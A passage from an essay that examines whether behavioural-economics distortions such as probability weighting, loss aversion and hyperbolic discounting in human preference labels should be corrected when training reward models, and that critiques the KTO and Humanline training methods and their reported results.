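Choices between two options would be a better test, because random choosing pulls the results towards 50-50 and so can't create the pattern. They are also closer to what reward models learn from. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical choices for mirrors and lotteries. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, but not with mirrors.

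Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the theory on principles of perception that also apply without risk. Wakker argues that complexity helps explain the weighting curve but doesn't replace it. Researchers can still use the curve to remove bias, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker did for health.

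Oprea and Wakker therefore both regard probability weighting as a mistake, but their accounts support different corrections. Wakker's account supports measuring annotators' weighting curves and adjusting for them. Oprea's gives more reason to simplify the question, because the curve depends on how researchers ask it. In the boxes experiment, asking people to state a value instead of choosing from a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. A curve measured with one question format may be a poor correction for answers given in another.

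If Simonsohn and colleagues are right, people who understand a gamble still overweight its rare outcomes, so clearer instructions won't remove the distortion from the labels. The distortion may still not be a considered preference, because a person can understand exactly what a gamble pays without noticing that their choices are inconsistent.

### Which habits would people stand by?

Among the habits that involve risk, the case for keeping probability weighting is the weakest, because people who endorse the axioms of expected utility reject it in principle. Developers who correct for it should still keep any caution that comes from how people value the outcomes, so they shouldn't attribute every cautious choice to probability weighting.

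The case for keeping loss aversion is stronger than the case for keeping the fourfold pattern. When Oprea repeated the experiment with 113 students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong. Some of the remaining 46% could be a real dislike of losing. If people's choices weight losses twice as much as gains, and 54% of the excess weight is a mistake, a reward model that removed only the mistake would weight losses 1.46 times as much as gains.

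This calculation is rough, and the true figure could be lower. Oprea cites experiments by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which risk itself made a problem harder, so people made more mistakes than in a version without risk. Some of the 46% may be mistakes of this kind.

A developer who keeps some loss aversion also has to decide what counts as a loss. People might defend giving extra weight to making someone worse off than they are now. They are less likely to defend changing their choice because "600 of 1,000 people live" was reworded as "400 of 1,000 people die", so the reward should measure losses from a fixed baseline that doesn't depend on the wording.

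**Discounting** combines impatience with inconsistency. People can have good reasons to want a benefit soon, and someone who discounts at a constant rate can be very impatient without reversing a choice. But a hyperbolic discounter who plans to wait for 110 and then takes the sooner 100 has made two conflicting judgments about the same choice.

Removing the inconsistency means choosing a constant discount rate, and the person's choices don't determine which one. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 per day, a benefit of 100 due in 30 days is worth 40 to the person now. An exponential curve that matches the hyperbolic one at one day gives a value of 23, and one that matches it at one year gives 78. The developer has to ask people how much patience they endorse, or decide for them.

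In a 2023 paper, Enke, Graeber and Oprea applied the mirror method to delayed payments and, as Oprea summarises the result, found that hyperbolic discounting comes mainly from insensitivity caused by complexity. If people respond too little to the length of a delay, they discount short delays too much and long ones too little, so neither rate shows how patient they want to be. Annotators' impatience is also a weaker reason to discount a benefit that goes to someone else. For example, an annotator's wish to have $100 today is not a reason to save one stranger this year instead of two next year.

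**Insensitivity to quantity** is the hardest distortion to defend when lives are at stake. In a passage that Wakker quotes, Kahneman and Tversky compare people's response to money with their perception of brightness and loudness, which grows more slowly than the stimulus itself. A second identical lamp may seem to add less light than the first, even though it adds just as much. Likewise, annotators may feel little difference between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths without believing that the additional deaths hardly matter.

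That is an argument by analogy. The experiments on boxes didn't test whether people would endorse their neglect of quantity. The argument also doesn't apply to goods whose value does diminish as quantity grows. Developers should correct for quantity only where each unit has an equal claim, and should check with annotators that they agree with the correction.

### KTO's value function

Some training methods build prospect theory into the training itself, which might look like a decision to keep the distortions. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced one that trains a language model directly on answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It needs neither a separate reward model nor pairs of answers. For each labelled answer y to a prompt x, the loss is:

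loss = λ_y − v(x, y)

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

The term r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) measures how much more likely the model in training (π) is to write the answer than a fixed reference model (π_ref), usually its starting version. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over answers the model in training would write, which KTO estimates roughly from each batch of data. The weight λ_y sets the importance of each answer, and equals λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. Here β controls how quickly the curve flattens and isn't the rationality parameter.

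The S-shaped function σ replaces the 1992 value function, which made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten as gains or losses grow. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a language model might give.

KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of answers, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on a mathematics test and direct preference optimisation scored 40.0%. When the team replaced KTO's curve with a straight line, its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

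These results don't show that the curve describes annotators. A "gain" in KTO is a rise in the probability of writing an answer, not a benefit that the answer describes. An answer about saving one person and an answer about saving 1,000 get the same value if they have the same label and r. The curve controls how strongly each example affects training. With β = 0.1, a desirable answer whose r is 30 above the reference point has less than a fifth of the influence of one at the reference point. This limits the effect of examples the model has already learned, which could help whether or not people value anything this way.

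KTO doesn't include loss aversion by default either, since it weights desirable and undesirable answers equally (λ_D = λ_U = 1). When the team gave undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, close to human loss aversion, the reasoning score fell from 52.6% to 30.5% and the mathematics score from 53.5% to 47.0%. Doubling the weight of desirable answers instead also lowered both scores. For most tasks, the team recommends giving desirable answers the same total weight as undesirable ones or slightly more, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

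If annotators' labels contain a distortion, KTO will learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers and λ_D equals λ_U, a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. In the earlier example, 88 of 100 annotators choose the safe plan because they treat a 1% risk as 5%, so KTO would make the safe plan relatively more likely.

The team also points out that KTO largely ignores examples whose labels strongly conflict with the model's predictions, which can protect it from mislabelled data. But when most annotators share a bias, the few correct labels are the ones likely to conflict with those predictions, so KTO may ignore them.

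### Humanline and probability weighting

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. Online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers, but it is much slower. Liu et al. propose that online training works better because its answers are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce.

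To imitate that perception, they apply the 1992 weighting function to the model's answers. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability p, and for tiny probabilities the function is close to p^γ. Since p is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), the distortion can be applied one token at a time. The resulting rule rejects a token if

π(token) / π_ref(token) < M · B

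where M is an upper limit on the ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. A token is therefore more likely to be rejected if the model in training finds it less likely than the reference model does.

The version for training uses two such tests, one for ratios that are too low and one for ratios that are too high. Rejected tokens stay in the answer but don't affect the update. Each test has its own Beta distribution with two adjustable parameters. If these parameters grow without limit, B stops varying, and the rule keeps a token only if its ratio lies in a fixed range:

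ε_P ≤ π(token) / π_ref(token) ≤ ε_R

This is the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, when the limits are 1 − ε and 1 + ε. PPO's designers added clipping to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a form of human probability weighting that the designers included by accident.

Their practical method clips the ratios to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. It also updates the reference model every few steps to match a recent version of the model in training.

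On instruction-following, models trained online beat a strong model's answers 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. Humanline closed this gap using the offline data, and with GRPO it ran more than six times faster than online training. On mathematics problems, it matched online GRPO's accuracy of 59.3% while collecting new answers 64 times less often. Humanline still needed good data, and it performed worse when the reference model assigned very low probability to the offline answers.

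Ethayarajh says in Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a related approach. The method can be useful even if the psychological explanation for it is wrong, and there are several reasons to doubt that explanation.

The weighting curve comes from gambles over money, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed only that it was accurate for probabilities between 5% and 95%. If each token in a 100-token answer had a 50% chance, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Nobody has measured how people perceive such a probability, and annotators never see it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to language models' outputs, but they consider it intractable to measure people's perceptions over so many possible answers.

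The theorem also links clipping to human perception only weakly. With γ = 0.61, the 1992 estimate for gains, B averages 0.38 and varies widely. Clipping requires both parameters of the Beta distribution to go to infinity, whereas the human γ lies between 0 and 1 and the other parameter is fixed at 1. Under clipping, the limits ε_P and ε_R can take almost any values, whatever the shape of the human curve. The theorem proves that a flexible family of rules includes both clipping and a rule derived from human perception, but not that clipping reproduces human perception.

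The experiments don't fill this gap, because no people took part in them. A reward model scored the answers about instructions, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify this update by the idea that standards change as the model improves, not by probability weighting. Clipping was still necessary to match online training.

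Success on mathematics is particularly hard to attribute to human perception, because the reward depended on the format and correctness of the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases might still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that both changes limit how much old data can alter the model in one update, which would help with any kind of reward.

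A more direct test would measure how likely annotators perceive different answers to be, then check whether Humanline works best when its settings match those measurements. Even a positive result would concern the probability that a model writes an answer, not the probability of an accident described in it. If a reward model has learned to penalise a stated 1% risk as though it were 5%, Humanline will train the language model on that penalty just as online training would, but faster.
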